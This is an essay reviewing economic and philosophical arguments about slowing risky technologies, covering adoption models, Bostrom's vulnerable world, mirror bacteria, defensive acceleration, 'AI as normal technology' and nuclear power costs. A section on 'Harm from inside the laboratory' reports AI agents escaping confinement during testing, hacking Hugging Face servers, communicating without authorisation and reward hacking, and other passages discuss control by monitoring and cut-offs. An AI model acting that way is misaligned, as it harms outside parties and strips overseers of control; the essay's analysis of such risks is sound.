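
Here *μ* is the current probability that a disaster is coming, *λ* is the rate at which it would arrive if so, and *η* is the chance that the sector could not switch back. If every sector could switch back, *η* would be zero and each should adopt the technology as soon as it was more productive.

Each year without a disaster lowers *μ*, the estimated chance of disaster, so it is best to adopt the technology first in the sectors where the damage would be smallest and add the others later. In one numerical example, Acemoglu and Lensman start with a 20 percent chance of disaster and an average wait of 20 years before it would occur. The chance falls to about 8 percent after 20 years without a disaster and to about 3 percent after 40. If the new technology grows by 2.6 percent a year and the old one by 2 percent, full adoption takes about 40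 years.

If the technology improves by 3.8 percent a year, adoption takes almost 60 years. A technology that improves faster should thus spread more slowly, because Acemoglu and Lensman assume that damage is large and rises in proportion to the technology's capability. Faster growth also shifts more of the total benefit into the distant future, so a short delay loses a smaller share of it. If the damage in a sector is smaller than the output it gains, faster growth instead favours wider adoption.

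The figures of 40 and 60 years are illustrations rather than forecasts, since nobody has measured most of the quantities behind them. The model has a single representative household that lives forever, so nobody dies while waiting for the technology. This makes delay look less harmful than it would to someone who counts the lives of people alive today.

Acemoglu and Lensman also find that firms adopt too quickly when they bear only part of the damage. In the two-period example, suppose a firm receives all the benefits but would bear only 50 of the permanent loss of 200. Deploying at once is then worth 14 to the firm and waiting is worth 9, so the firm will deploy at once, even though the expected value to society of doing so is minus 1. Acemoglu and Lensman suggest taxing the use of the technology or keeping it out of the most dangerous sectors for a time.

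Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, makes the opposite assumption about learning. In his two-period model, people discover harm only by using the technology, and wider use makes discovery more likely. Suppose full adoption brings a benefit of 10 per period but has a 40 percent chance of also causing 30 of damage. The expected result in the first period is a loss of 2. People then know whether the technology is harmful and can keep it only if it is not, so the expected benefit in the second period is 6. Ignoring discounting, adopting at once has a total expected value of 4, whereas people who wait learn nothing about the harm.

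That result holds only if people can abandon the technology. Gans compares the best first-period adoption rate with the rate that would be best if no learning were possible. An optimist here is someone who would adopt the technology on present evidence, and a pessimist is someone who would not.

| How people learn | Adoption is reversible | Adoption is irreversible |
|---|---|---|
| Only through use | Faster | Slower for an optimist, possibly faster for a pessimist |
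| Through time or laboratory tests | No change | Slower for an optimist, no change for a pessimist |

A pessimist can have reason to adopt an irreversible technology sooner, because a small trial may be the only way to find out whether the pessimism is right. In the earlier example, the technology had a 10 percent chance of causing a permanent loss of 200. If only use can reveal the danger, waiting is now worth nothing, because people would know no more in the second period than in the first. If a trial at a tenth of full scale does a tenth of the damage and still reveals the danger, it is worth 1 in the first period and 9 in the second, minus an expected loss of 2. The total of 8 is better than waiting and much better than full deployment.

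The right assumption depends on the harm. Gans notes that laboratories already test drugs and building materials before sale, but that tests work less well when the harm depends on how people respond. A social media algorithm may look harmless in a short test but change behaviour once millions of people use it. Gans is mainly concerned with misinformation, job losses and cyberattacks, which societies can survive and respond to. Learning through use does not help with a harm that might kill everyone the first time it appears, unless smaller failures come first.

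Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) allow for both kinds of learning in *Technology Speed Limits*. In their model, a firm decides how far to scale up a technology in each period and can never scale it back down. The firm may know more than the regulator, and it is more willing to take risks than society is, because it avoids some of the harm or gets an outsized share of the gains. They show that the best rule is an adaptive speed limit, a cap on how much the technology can grow in each period. The regulator raises the cap faster or slower as evidence comes in.

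The regulator sets the cap at the pace at which it would scale up the technology itself, given only its own information. A firm that wants to go faster has to stop at the cap. A firm that chooses to go slower must have learned something worrying or see some advantage in keeping its options open. Since the firm is more willing than society to take risks, any reason that makes the firm hold back is an even stronger reason for society to want it to. The regulator therefore doesn't need to know what the firm knows or push it to speed up.

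This conclusion assumes that scaling up is irreversible and that the firm errs towards speed. If fear of lawsuits made a firm too cautious, a cap would not correct this. Koh and Sanguanmoo describe the rule as the best in the worst case, but the worst case refers to what the firm knows and wants. The rule is not maximin, because the regulator still weighs the technology's dangers by their probability.

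Koh and Sanguanmoo's earlier *Robust Technology Regulation* (2024) recommended a fixed tax on research and development up to a hard quota. Another argument for the speed limit in the newer model is that a regulator would still want to keep to it later. Under other rules, a firm might change its behaviour to try to get the regulator to revise them. If the number of possible technology levels is finite, the adaptive speed limit is the only rule that avoids this problem and gives the best worst-case guarantee.

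None of this determines how low the cap should be, and the best cap might be too high to restrain anyone now. Koh and Sanguanmoo think the 2023 open letter calling for a pause in giant AI experiments seems premature in hindsight, because people have since learned a great deal from more powerful systems, which have not caused significant harm.

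## The case for speed with a few exceptions

Koh and Sanguanmoo's speed limit could apply to any technology. Many people who share the accelerationists' view of progress would apply such limits only to a short list of technologies. They need a test for the list strict enough to exclude most of the things people fear.

### Why the label "technology" settles little

Elmore takes the term "bucket error" from Anna Salamon, who describes a girl who believes that real writers never misspell a word. When she hears that she has misspelled one, she runs off in tears, convinced that she can't be a writer. Elmore thinks people who argue about technology in general make the same mistake, whether they like it or distrust it. Enthusiasts who list its triumphs, for instance, tend to leave out nuclear and chemical weapons.

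Elmore suggests that AI could just as well be classed with weapons or, at a more advanced stage, with "alien minds". But whether people reach an alarming or a reassuring conclusion will then depend on whether they class AI as an "alien mind" or as "software", and choosing a category teaches them nothing about AI. Her other advice, to ask how this particular technology could do harm and whether that could really happen, is more useful.

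### The vulnerable world hypothesis

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn without being able to put them back. Most balls so far have been white, meaning beneficial, and some have been shades of grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Bostrom thinks humanity has avoided one through luck rather than careful policy.

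Bostrom hypothesises that if technological development continues, people will at some point gain capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves what he calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". In this condition, police cannot reliably stop individuals from doing things that almost everyone condemns, and states cannot reliably solve global problems when their vital security interests are at stake. People also have very diverse motives, and a few would destroy civilisation even if doing so badly harmed them too. By devastation Bostrom means anything at least as bad as the death of 15 percent of the world's population or a fall of more than half in global output that lasts over a decade, which is a much lower threshold than existential catastrophe.

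Bostrom distinguishes four kinds of vulnerability. In a Type-1 case, mass destruction becomes too easy. After the physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, scientists learned that a bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are hard to make. Bostrom imagines a world in which a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery were enough. In that world, Szilard could not have persuaded his colleagues to keep quiet without telling them why, and a ban on nuclear physics would have made every physicist try to guess the reason.

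The number of people who can use a weapon matters as much as its power. If one person in a million would destroy a city given the chance, and a billion people can use the weapon, about 1,000 will do it. If only 10,000 specialists can use it, the expected number is 0.01. A weapon that could kill billions in a single release would still be a Type-1 vulnerability even if it took five semi-skilled people a year to make.

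In a Type-2a case, powerful actors have an incentive to cause the destruction. This would have been true during the Cold War if missile submarines had been easy to track and missile launches hard to detect. The side that struck first would have come through fairly unharmed, so fear of the other would have given each side a reason to strike first. In a Type-2b case, a great many people each do slight damage that adds up to devastation. Climate change would be an example if the greenhouse gases that are likely to warm the planet by about 3°C warmed it by 15 or 20°C instead.

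Type-0 is an accident nobody had reason to expect. In 1942 Edward Teller, one of the scientists on the American bomb project, worried that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Scientists calculated that it would not, and the first test in 1945 proved them right. Before the Castle Bravo test in 1954, scientists calculated a yield of 6 megatons, or 8 at most. The actual yield was 15, because a form of lithium they had expected to contribute nothing contributed more than the rest. Bostrom remarks that it was lucky the mistake was in the yield calculation and not in the one about the atmosphere.

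Bostrom regards the hypothesis as an open question, but he thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false. He rejects halting all technological development because permanent stagnation would itself be an existential catastrophe. He argues that general protection against Type-1 inventions would require real-time surveillance of everyone in the world, which in some cases would have to be in place before the invention appears.

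*Enlightenment values in a vulnerable world* assumes for the sake of argument that such an invention exists and still rejects this remedy. One good reason to reject it is that such surveillance could itself bring about Toby Ord's "world in chains". Bostrom also lists milder measures against a limited set of dangers, such as background checks in some laboratories and leaving DNA synthesis to a few closely monitored companies. These measures fit a short list of exceptions much better.

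### A checklist for exceptions

Together with the earlier arguments about ruin and waiting, Bostrom's cases suggest five conditions for an exception:

- The worst case has no clear upper limit.
- People cannot undo the harm once they notice it.
- The harm reaches people who never chose the risk.
- Attack is easier than defence.
- Nobody can safely try the technology on a small scale first.

The first condition matters most. Extinction is irreversible, but few people would drop the presumption for progress because a technology threatened a single species of beetle. The last condition rules out learning by use, which *You don't understand the offense defense balance pt 1* describes as the usual way of making technologies safer.

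The fourth condition must be read more broadly to cover accidents, since they have no attacker. For a self-spreading organism, the test is whether it can spread faster than people can protect themselves.

A technology can also meet all five conditions in a hypothetical scenario but pose almost no real danger. Some physicists have studied whether a particle accelerator could start a process that turns the whole planet into "strange matter", and their analysis put the chance at practically zero. A technology should therefore count as an exception only if specialists have also examined how it could cause the harm and failed to rule that mechanism out.

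### Mirror life

Many of the molecules in living things could exist in two mirror-image forms, like a left and a right hand. Life on Earth uses only left-handed amino acids in its proteins and only right-handed sugars in its DNA. A mirror bacterium would have all of these molecules reversed. Chemists can already make some mirror-image proteins, but nobody has made a mirror cell.

In December 2024, 38 scientists writing in *Science* urged researchers not to create mirror bacteria, and funders not to pay for the work, without compelling evidence that it would be safe. They included the Nobel laureates Jack Szostak and Greg Winter, and Kate Adamala, who had been working towards a mirror cell. Immune systems recognise germs partly by the shapes of their molecules, so they might not respond properly to mirror bacteria, whose molecules would be reversed. The viruses and predators that keep ordinary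 bacteria in check might also fail against them. The scientists feared lethal infections in people, animals and plants across many ecosystems. They thought the technology was at least a decade away.

| Condition | New drug | Nuclear power station | Mirror bacterium |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst case without a clear limit | No | No | Possibly |
| Harm that people cannot undo | For patients already hurt | For decades, in one region | Probably |
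| Reaches people who never chose the risk | Rarely | Yes, those living nearby | Yes, perhaps worldwide |
| Spreads faster than people can protect themselves | No | No | Probably |
| No safe small trial | No | No | Yes, if a single escape is enough |

Holding back also sacrifices little in this case. No industry depends on mirror bacteria, and the scientists did not want to stop work on mirror-image molecules, which could make good drugs because the body breaks them down slowly. At meetings in Paris and Manchester in 2025, researchers disagreed about how close to a living mirror cell the work should get. Some would stop before building a mirror ribosome, the part of a cell that assembles proteins, while others thought it too useful for making drugs to give up. No treaty forbids making a mirror cell, so restraint still depends on scientists and funders agreeing to it.

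### Slowing all science to avoid one discovery

Scientists saw the danger of mirror life long before anyone could build it. If dangerous discoveries usually come without such warning, slowing all research might seem safer. Clancy (2024) tests this idea for engineered pandemics in *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks*. He estimates that, without this danger, the average dollar spent on science does about 70 times as much good as a dollar given to someone who earns $50,000 a year.

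He first works through a simplified case. Parents know that around the time of their child's birth, small groups will learn to make deadly viruses, and that from then on everyone will face an extra chance *d* of dying each year. By stopping science for one year, the parents could put this off by a year. That would spare both the child and the grandchild a year of danger, but the grandchild would lose the benefits of a year of science. Let *x* be the proportion by which those benefits improve a lifetime through higher income, and *y* the proportion through longer life. The year of science is worth having if

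2*d* < *x* + *y*.

Clancy assumes that a year of science raises all later incomes by 0.25 percent, which improves a life by 0.125 percent on his scale of wellbeing. This is *x*. World life expectancy had been rising by about 0.34 years every year, and he credits science with 56 percent of that, or about 0.19 years. For a life of 72.8 years, this is a gain of 0.26 percent, which is *y*. The year of science is therefore worth having if *d* is below about 0.2 percent. In his fuller models the limit is between roughly 0.12 and 0.15 percent. At 0.15 percent, engineered viruses would kill 12 million of today's eight billion people every year.

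Clancy estimates the actual danger from a tournament in which 170 people made forecasts, debated them in groups and revised them. About half were superforecasters, people with a strong record on short-term questions, and the rest were experts in relevant subjects. The median superforecaster gave a 4 percent chance that by 2100 an engineered pathogen would kill more than 1 percent of humanity within five years, and the median expert gave about 10 percent. Clancy converts the forecasts into extra mortality of 0.002 percent a year for the superforecasters and 0.04 percent for the experts. Even the higher figure is a third of his strictest limit, so on either forecast science should continue at full speed.

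The risk of extinction changes the result, because the experts' estimate of it is about 140 times the superforecasters'. In one version of the model with the experts' figures, faster science is a mistake for anyone who values humanity's long-run future at more than 100 years of the world's present welfare. Making the extinction risk 140 times lower, with the other figures unchanged, raises that threshold to about 14,000 years. Clancy leans towards the superforecasters, but the model can't settle the matter because the two groups disagree so much and the evidence behind their estimates is thin. Only 14 of the experts specialised in biosecurity, and the tournament took place in 2022, before chatbots that can help with laboratory work were widely available.

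Clancy compares having more science of every kind with having less of every kind. Stopping only the dangerous work would be much easier to justify. Suppose one line of research produces 1 percent of the benefits of science and all of the danger. Stopping only that line would sacrifice a hundredth of the benefits lost by stopping all science, so the limit in the simple case falls from about 0.2 percent to about 0.002 percent, roughly the superforecasters' estimate. With these invented shares, even people who expect little danger could favour stopping that line of research while speeding up the rest.

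### Lions and lambs

That calculation assumes that people can pick out the dangerous line of research. The mathematician John von Neumann thought they couldn't, in a 1955 article that Clancy quotes at length. He argued that the parts of technology were so intertwined that suppressing one would in the long run require suppressing them all. He thought useful and harmful techniques lay so close together that "it is never possible to separate the lions from the lambs", and that attempts to keep military science secret worked for perhaps five years. He expected people to cope, if imperfectly.

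The history of nuclear weapons supports only part of von Neumann's argument. The Soviet Union tested a bomb four years after the United States did, much as his estimate would suggest. Yet only nine states have nuclear weapons, because the knowledge is of little use without plutonium or enriched uranium. Biology may suit his argument better. Clancy cites a 2014 book by Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who found that makers of biological weapons had struggled mainly with the laboratory work and much less with getting materials. Skill is harder to control than uranium, and AI models may increasingly supply it. The mirror ribosome is also the kind of case von Neumann had in mind, since the same step leads to new drugs and to a mirror cell.

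Clancy replies that even a few years of separation could be valuable if AI is about to transform what people can defend against. A temporary delay can be useful as long as somebody builds the defences in the meantime.

### Building defences first

Differential technological development means speeding up protective technologies relative to dangerous ones. Bostrom (2002) was an early advocate in *Existential Risks*. *Beyond Defensive Technology* quotes a later paper by Anders Sandberg, Allan Dafoe and others, who would delay technologies that increase risk and advance both defences and safer substitutes.

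Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, puts more weight on speeding up defences. He calls his version "d/acc", for "decentralized and democratic, differential defensive acceleration". *d/acc* (2025) describes an imagined pandemic in 2042 that could be five times worse than COVID-19. Filters already clean most indoor air, and pocket testers can detect the virus within days of its discovery. The outbreak dies away even though only 60 percent of people wear a mask after a warning and stay home if infected, without any need for a research ban or a lockdown.

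Buterin wants defences that do not hand control to a central authority, because that authority may be the source of the danger. He notes that governments funded research to make viruses more dangerous, and that COVID-19 may have come from that research. He also thinks general slowdowns are unstable outside a totalitarian world, since whoever cheats most will get ahead.

The physicist Michael Nielsen likes the vision but doubts that it is enough. In *Notes on Vitalik Buterin's techno-optimism* (2023), he points out that most technologies have both protective and harmful uses, and that many countries describe their nuclear weapons as defensive. He also asks who will pay for safety. It benefits everyone, including people who contribute nothing, so markets supply too little of it. The makers of COVID-19 vaccines kept almost none of the value they created, and Nielsen thinks the world would be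 better off in the long run if they had earned ten times as much. Nordhaus found that innovators keep about 2 percent of the benefit of their innovations, which is good for consumers but gives companies little reason to develop a defence before a disaster creates demand for it.

Nielsen worries most about "recipes for ruin", technologies that could threaten civilisation and that anyone could easily make once they knew how. Air filters would not help against Bostrom's hypothetical bomb made from glass and a battery. Nielsen thinks the only sensible protection against such recipes, if they exist, is not to discover them, and d/acc includes no plan for that.

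AI safety researchers objected that if superintelligence is only a few years away, there may be no time to build the defences Buterin wants. He found this the most compelling criticism of his earlier essay. He would first impose legal liability on the people who use, supply and develop AI systems, and perhaps on the owners of poorly secured equipment that an AI system takes over. If that proved too weak, he would want the ability to cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99 percent for one or two years. To do this, industrial AI chips could be designed to stop working unless three international bodies signed a new permission every week. He concedes that governments usually exempt their armed forces from safety rules, although he considers militaries the most likely source of an AI disaster.

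### The record of false alarms

An accelerationist can object that people have called many technologies uniquely dangerous and have usually been wrong. That record should make anyone suspicious of a new alarm, but it is weak evidence about rare catastrophes. Suppose people had raised 50 such alarms and all had been false. That would still happen nearly 5 percent of the time if 6 percent of such alarms were real, so the record could not rule out a 6 percent chance that the next one is real. At that chance, restraint is right if ignoring a real alarm would be more than about 16 times as bad as heeding a false one. Elmore adds that if an earlier technology had destroyed the planet, nobody would be here to count it.

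The checklist would also have excluded most of the old alarms. Early electrical wiring caused shocks and fires, but the harm was local, and a town could try electric light on one street. Teller's fear about the atmosphere is a harder case, because in 1942 it met every condition on the widened reading. The physicists removed the reason for an exception by doing the calculations, without having to abandon nuclear research for a generation. Anyone who proposes an exception should say what evidence would end it, as the scientists who warned about mirror bacteria did.

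Holding back a technology sacrifices more when other technologies depend on it. *AI risks are not fundamentally unique* compares pausing AI now to pausing electricity in 1880, which would have held up most other technologies. AI that can replace human labour may come to drive nearly all economic growth. If it does, a false alarm about AI would do far more harm than one about mirror bacteria, and making AI an exception would require correspondingly stronger evidence of danger.

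## The case that AI is not an exception

Some people accept that a technology could deserve special restraint but think AI does not. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argue that AI is powerful in the way electricity was, and that people can keep control of it by fairly ordinary means. The AI researcher Matthew Barnett, who compared pausing AI to pausing electricity in 1880, expects AI to change the world much more than electricity did, but denies that its risks are new in kind. The two views conflict about how much AI will change the world, so evidence for one is often evidence against the other.

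### AI as ordinary technology

In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), Narayanan and Kapoor call AI "normal" to mean that its effects depend on how people and institutions take it up. They divide this process into four stages and expect it to take decades. A normal technology can still have major effects, and they call electricity and the internet normal too.

| Stage | What happens | What slows it |
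|---|---|---|
| Invention | Researchers develop a new method, such as large language models | Cost of computing, researchers crowding around the same ideas |
| Product development | Companies build something useful with it | Errors that appear only in real use, know-how that nobody has written down |
| Adoption | A person or firm decides to use the product | Time to change habits and learn the risks |
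| Diffusion | Use spreads and organisations change to suit it | Company structures, laws and social norms |

For nearly 40 years after Edison's first central generating station opened, electricity did little for productivity. Factory owners gained much from it only after they redesigned their buildings around production lines and changed how they hired and trained workers.

Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread most slowly where mistakes can hurt people. They had earlier listed about 50 uses of software that predicts people's behaviour to make decisions about them, such as judging criminal risk. Most still relied on simple, decades-old statistical methods, largely because complex models fail in ways that testers do not foresee. One hospital tool for predicting sepsis did well in internal tests but missed two thirds of cases in practice. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already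 prescribed antibiotics to treat the sepsis.

People also don't always use the AI they have access to. Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) report in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* that almost a year after OpenAI released "thinking" models in ChatGPT, fewer than 1 percent of users tried them on any given day.

Many people who use AI use it rarely. *AI as Normal Technology* cites a study that found that 40 percent of US adults used generative AI in August 2024, but for only 0.5 to 3.5 percent of work hours. Use has probably grown since then.

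### Control without solving alignment

People who fear superintelligence usually doubt that anyone could stop a very capable AI system from gaining power, so they rely on alignment. Narayanan and Kapoor would rather prevent AI systems from gaining dangerous power. They want developers and users to audit AI systems, monitor them while they run, install automatic cut-offs and give each system only the access its task requires. They do not want a person to approve every decision, because either that person would approve decisions without properly checking them or the business would lose out to less careful competitors.

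They think companies will often have good reason to do this. Among self-driving car firms, Waymo was the most careful and has been the most successful, while Cruise lost its licence and Uber had to sell its self-driving unit. But they concede that markets and regulators have done much worse with social media, where it is hard to trace a harm to a product. They also leave military AI out of their analysis, which is a large gap because Buterin considers militaries the most likely source of an AI disaster.

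In a well-known thought experiment, an AI system told to make paperclips seizes the world's resources to make more of them. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that nobody would give such a system important powers. If a robot sent to buy paperclips "as quickly as possible" broke traffic laws or stole the paperclips, its owners would shut it down and redesign it. A system might behave well in tests and badly later, but they regard this as an engineering problem, since developers can inspect a system's internals and use other AI systems to detect deception.

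All this is easier if AI never becomes much more capable than people who have AI tools of their own. To test that, Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people, particularly teams, at forecasting geopolitical events or at persuading people to act against their own interests. They think good forecasters are already nearly as accurate as chance allows. Scott Alexander, a co-author of the scenario *AI 2027*, objected that evolution never selected humans for forecasting, so there is no reason to think they are near the maximum. Narayanan and Kapoor answered that they meant people with training and tools, whose abilities are not fixed by biology.

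The forecasting prediction is the easier of the two to check, because people and AI systems can answer the same questions and their answers can be compared with what happens. If people and AI systems remain similarly accurate for years, both may have reached the limit that Narayanan and Kapoor describe. If AI systems become much more accurate than the best human teams, the argument about control will lose one of its main supports.

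### Resilience instead of restriction

Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment a "speculative" risk, meaning that its true probability may be zero and that research could settle the question. They compare it to an asteroid that astronomers in early 2025 gave a 2 percent chance of hitting the Earth. The asteroid was always going to either hit or miss, and further measurements settled which. Nuclear war is different in their view, because more observation will probably not reveal whether it will happen.

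The distinction is sound, but it doesn't make the risk less important. A 2 percent chance of disaster counts the same in a decision that people must make today, whichever kind of uncertainty it comes from. If research can remove the uncertainty, that is a reason to wait for the answer before doing something irreversible, as in the two-period example above. *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, by the AI Futures Project, which also wrote *AI 2027*, likewise disputes setting speculative risks apart and then giving them low priority.

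Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to fund research on the risks, but doubt that anyone can identify most of them before deployment. If they are right, waiting would teach people little. They also think that estimates of the risk of AI catastrophe are personal judgments with no solid basis, and that a state should not restrict people's freedom because of beliefs that reasonable people can reject. This argument about freedom has some force against strict licensing or a ban, but less against milder measures such as requiring developers to report accidents, which they support.

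Their alternative is resilience, the capacity to withstand harm and recover from it. Against AI-written phishing emails, for example, they would rely on email filters and secure browsers rather than on a model that refuses to write persuasive messages, because the model cannot distinguish a marketer's request from a thief's. They oppose most attempts to limit who can have powerful AI because such limits concentrate the technology in a few companies, and a flaw in a model that everyone uses would then expose everyone at once.

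The journalist Derek Thompson (2026), in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, asked whether AI is a normal technology. According to Narayanan and Kapoor, he agrees with them about jobs, since unemployment was below 5 percent and employment and wages were rising even in work that had seemed easy to automate. But he thinks AI's unforeseen dangers justify extraordinary government powers. Narayanan and Kapoor replied in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026). They argue that models anyone can download are at most a few months behind the best ones, so restricting the best ones gains only those months. They think governments would do better to help hospitals, schools and power grids find their own security flaws, and to screen orders for synthetic DNA.

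In the same essay, they concede that an attacker "does not need to go through the slow process of organizational adoption". Their argument for staying calm about misuse therefore depends on defenders gaining more from AI than attackers do. They admit that early internet worms temporarily upset that balance and that AI might do so again. They also admit that the US government has been slow to fund resilience, so part of the protection they prefer does not exist yet.

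### Harm from inside the laboratory

Slow adoption protects people only from systems that cannot do damage until someone adopts them. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had escaped confinement during internal testing and broken into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Toner (2026), a former OpenAI board member, calls it the first cyberattack that AI conceived, designed and carried out. Olson (2026) recounts in *Don't be seduced by the language of AI* that the attacks ran from May to late July and involved more than 1,200 agents, which are AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own.

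This is awkward for Narayanan and Kapoor, who hold that risks arise when people deploy AI, not when they develop it. Careful adoption of AI by hospitals and banks could not have protected Hugging Face, and a regulator who inspected only finished products would have had nothing to inspect. Their paperclip argument also looks weaker. The agents did misbehave in a test, as Narayanan and Kapoor would expect of a badly designed system, but they did the damage during the test, and nobody shut them down at once.

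Olson gives the best defence of the ordinary view. She objects to commentators who describe the agents as conspirators who sacrificed themselves for one another. In its own investigation, OpenAI blamed extreme persistence on hard tasks, unauthorised communication between agents, and reward hacking, or scoring well on a task in a way its designers did not intend. By her account, OpenAI had noticed warning signs months earlier and failed to act. If so, the remedies are those Narayanan and Kapoor recommend, such as restricted access, monitoring and automatic cut-offs. But developers would have to apply them inside the laboratory, before any product exists, and the public would depend on one company's diligence until outsiders could check it.

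AI also spreads fastest in the laboratories. The Foundation for American Innovation's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* (2026) expects each leading developer's workforce, counting AI systems, to grow from thousands to hundreds of thousands within a year or two. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* acknowledges that full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own successors, might raise the risk of people losing control.

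Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that self-improvement would lead to superintelligence, because an AI system cannot remove obstacles in the outside world by improving its own design. A new drug would still need clinical trials, however intelligent its inventor. This argument is good when applied to benefits and jobs but weaker when applied to harm, because breaking into a server requires nothing like a clinical trial, as they accept in the case of human attackers. In a footnote, they say that their whole thesis is more likely to be wrong if AI achieves recursive self-improvement.

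In 2025, Kapoor and Narayanan thought that AI researchers were nowhere close to achieving self-improving AI, but by November 2026 they were giving the possibility more attention. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) announced a research organisation that will measure progress towards it. They expect capabilities to keep improving quickly, but see a growing gap between tasks where success is easy to check and open-ended ones. When they had frontier agents do open-ended AI research, expert reviewers firmly rejected the resulting papers. This suggests that AI research still needs people. It offers little reassurance about laboratory accidents, because the Hugging Face agents did not have to be good researchers to escape.

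### Pausing electricity in 1880

In *AI risks are not fundamentally unique*, Barnett considers people who say they favour technology and growth but make a single exception for AI. Simple growth models predict that AI able to replace human labour would raise economic growth tenfold or more. He argues that AI would then drive nearly all improvement in living standards, so stopping it would mean stopping progress in general, as stopping electricity in 1880 would have.

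Suppose growth would be 2 percent a year without such AI and 20 percent with it. After ten years, incomes would be 22 percent higher than at the start without it, and about six times as high with it. On these assumptions, a person who supports progress except in AI opposes nine tenths of the possible annual growth.

But the length of the pause matters a great deal. If people held growth at 2 percent for two years and then let it rise to 20, incomes at each later date would be about 28 percent lower than without the pause. That is a large loss, but people would reach every level of income less than two years late. In the rule for weighing errors, Barnett's argument raises both *F*, the cost of a false alarm, and *M*, the cost of a missed warning, since a catastrophe that killed everyone would also end the growth. Fast growth is therefore a much stronger objection to a permanent ban than to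 a short pause, and it doesn't show that AI is safe. One reader wrote that people should accept lower growth if that notably reduced the chance of everyone being killed.

Another reader doubted that a pause would stop growth. Even if basic AI capability stayed at its 2027 level, he expected growth to rise above 5 percent a year as companies adapted existing models to uses such as robotics. He also expected robots to replace at least 10 percent of manual labour by 2030, and thought the remaining problems were ordinary engineering. At 5 percent a year, incomes would still rise by 63 percent in a decade.

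Barnett was very sceptical that robots would take over a tenth of current manual labour by 2030, with or without a pause. He pointed out that most proposals for a pause would limit the supply of AI chips, which robot developers also need, partly to generate training data in computer simulations. He conceded that such limits would slow robotics less than language models, since a lack of data holds robotics back more than a lack of computing power does.

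The disagreement is partly about what a pause would cover. A limit on chips could slow the use of existing AI, while a rule against training more capable models need not. In the analogy to pausing electricity in 1880, the second rule would be closer to banning more powerful generators while letting factories install existing ones than to switching electricity off. If factories needed nearly 40 years to learn how to use electricity, a delay of a year or two in better generators might have done little harm. Narayanan and Kapoor offer their account of diffusion as a reason not to fear AI, but it also suggests that a short pause in frontier development would do less harm than Barnett thinks.

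### Farmers and hunter-gatherers

Barnett also denies that AI is unusual in threatening to end the world. Human extinction would be new, he says, but earlier technologies destroyed what people at the time regarded as the world. Farming led to wars, slavery and the replacement of whole populations, and many hunter-gatherer cultures disappeared. Their members did not generally think of humanity as one group, so for them the end of their culture was the end of everything that mattered. Yet later generations have reason to be glad that farming spread. Barnett expects people and AI systems to live together peacefully, and he considers the risk of extinction credible but small. If people did die out, he argues, AI successors could carry on much of what is valuable.

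The comparison with farming shows that a technology can be a catastrophe for the people who live through it and still benefit those who come later, but not that the people at risk should have accepted it. A hunter-gatherer tribe that foresaw its own destruction would have had a very good reason to resist farming, even if strangers thousands of years later would be better off. If anything, the precedent may be evidence that more technologies should have been treated as exceptions. Farming also left other people alive to enjoy its benefits, which human extinction would not.

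Readers of an earlier version of the post raised a related objection. One wrote that the first farmers wanted bread for themselves and their children, and would probably have refused to plant crops had they known it would lead to invasion and replacement. Barnett granted that people today can see the tradeoff more clearly than their ancestors could. He still thought farming had been a good trade in hindsight, and that the transition to AI would probably be more peaceful.

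The reader answered that most hunter-gatherers never made the trade, because farmers outnumbered them and then killed or displaced them. Barnett replied that, likewise, only a small number of people alive today are choosing to develop AI. This is true, but it helps his critics, because harm to people who never chose the risk is one of the conditions for treating a technology as an exception, and he concedes that AI meets it.

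## What past delays and past haste have cost

Nobody can measure what a pause in farming or electricity would have cost, but researchers have tried to measure the cost of delay or haste for several newer technologies. They compare what happened with what would probably have happened otherwise, and that imagined alternative is usually the weakest part of the estimate.

### Nuclear power

In *Prevented Mortality and Greenhouse Gas Emissions from Historical and Projected Nuclear Power*, Kharecha and Hansen estimated how many more people would have died if the world had burned fossil fuels instead of running nuclear plants between 1971 and 2009. They relied mainly on European death rates per terawatt-hour, roughly the electricity 100,000 American homes use in a year. Coal kills about 29 people per terawatt-hour, mostly through air pollution, and nuclear power kills about 0.07. They concluded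 that nuclear power had prevented 1.84 million deaths and caused about 4,900.

The death rates for coal and gas could be about four times too high or too low. The estimate depends even more on which fuel would have replaced nuclear power. Kharecha and Hansen assume that coal would have supplied about 95 percent of the replacement electricity, because coal plants are closer to nuclear plants in size and cost than gas plants are. Gas kills about a tenth as many people as coal per unit of electricity, so if gas had replaced all the nuclear power, the estimate would be nearer 180,000 deaths.

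Their estimate covers only reactors that were built. By the same rates, a large reactor that runs for a year in place of coal prevents about 225 deaths, so each cancelled reactor might have prevented thousands of deaths over its working life. But fear of accidents was only one reason for the cancellations. As Hansen and Tickner point out, American utilities had delayed 57 of 191 planned nuclear plants by September 1974, more than four years before the accident at Three Mile Island. Borrowing had become expensive, and demand for electricity was growing more slowly than expected.

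Germany is a better test of the harm that fear alone can do. It closed ten of its seventeen reactors between 2011 and 2017, eight of them within months of the Fukushima accident in Japan, for political rather than economic reasons. In a 2020 draft of *The Private and External Costs of Germany's Nuclear Phase-Out*, Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha used hourly records from German power plants to train an algorithm that predicts each plant's output with and without the closures. Coal plants and imports replaced most of the lost electricity. The draft estimates the cost at $12 billion a year, over 70 percent of it from air pollution deaths. An earlier version estimated about 1,100 such deaths a year, according to the Washington Examiner's *German nuclear phaseout is causing 1,100 additional deaths a year*.

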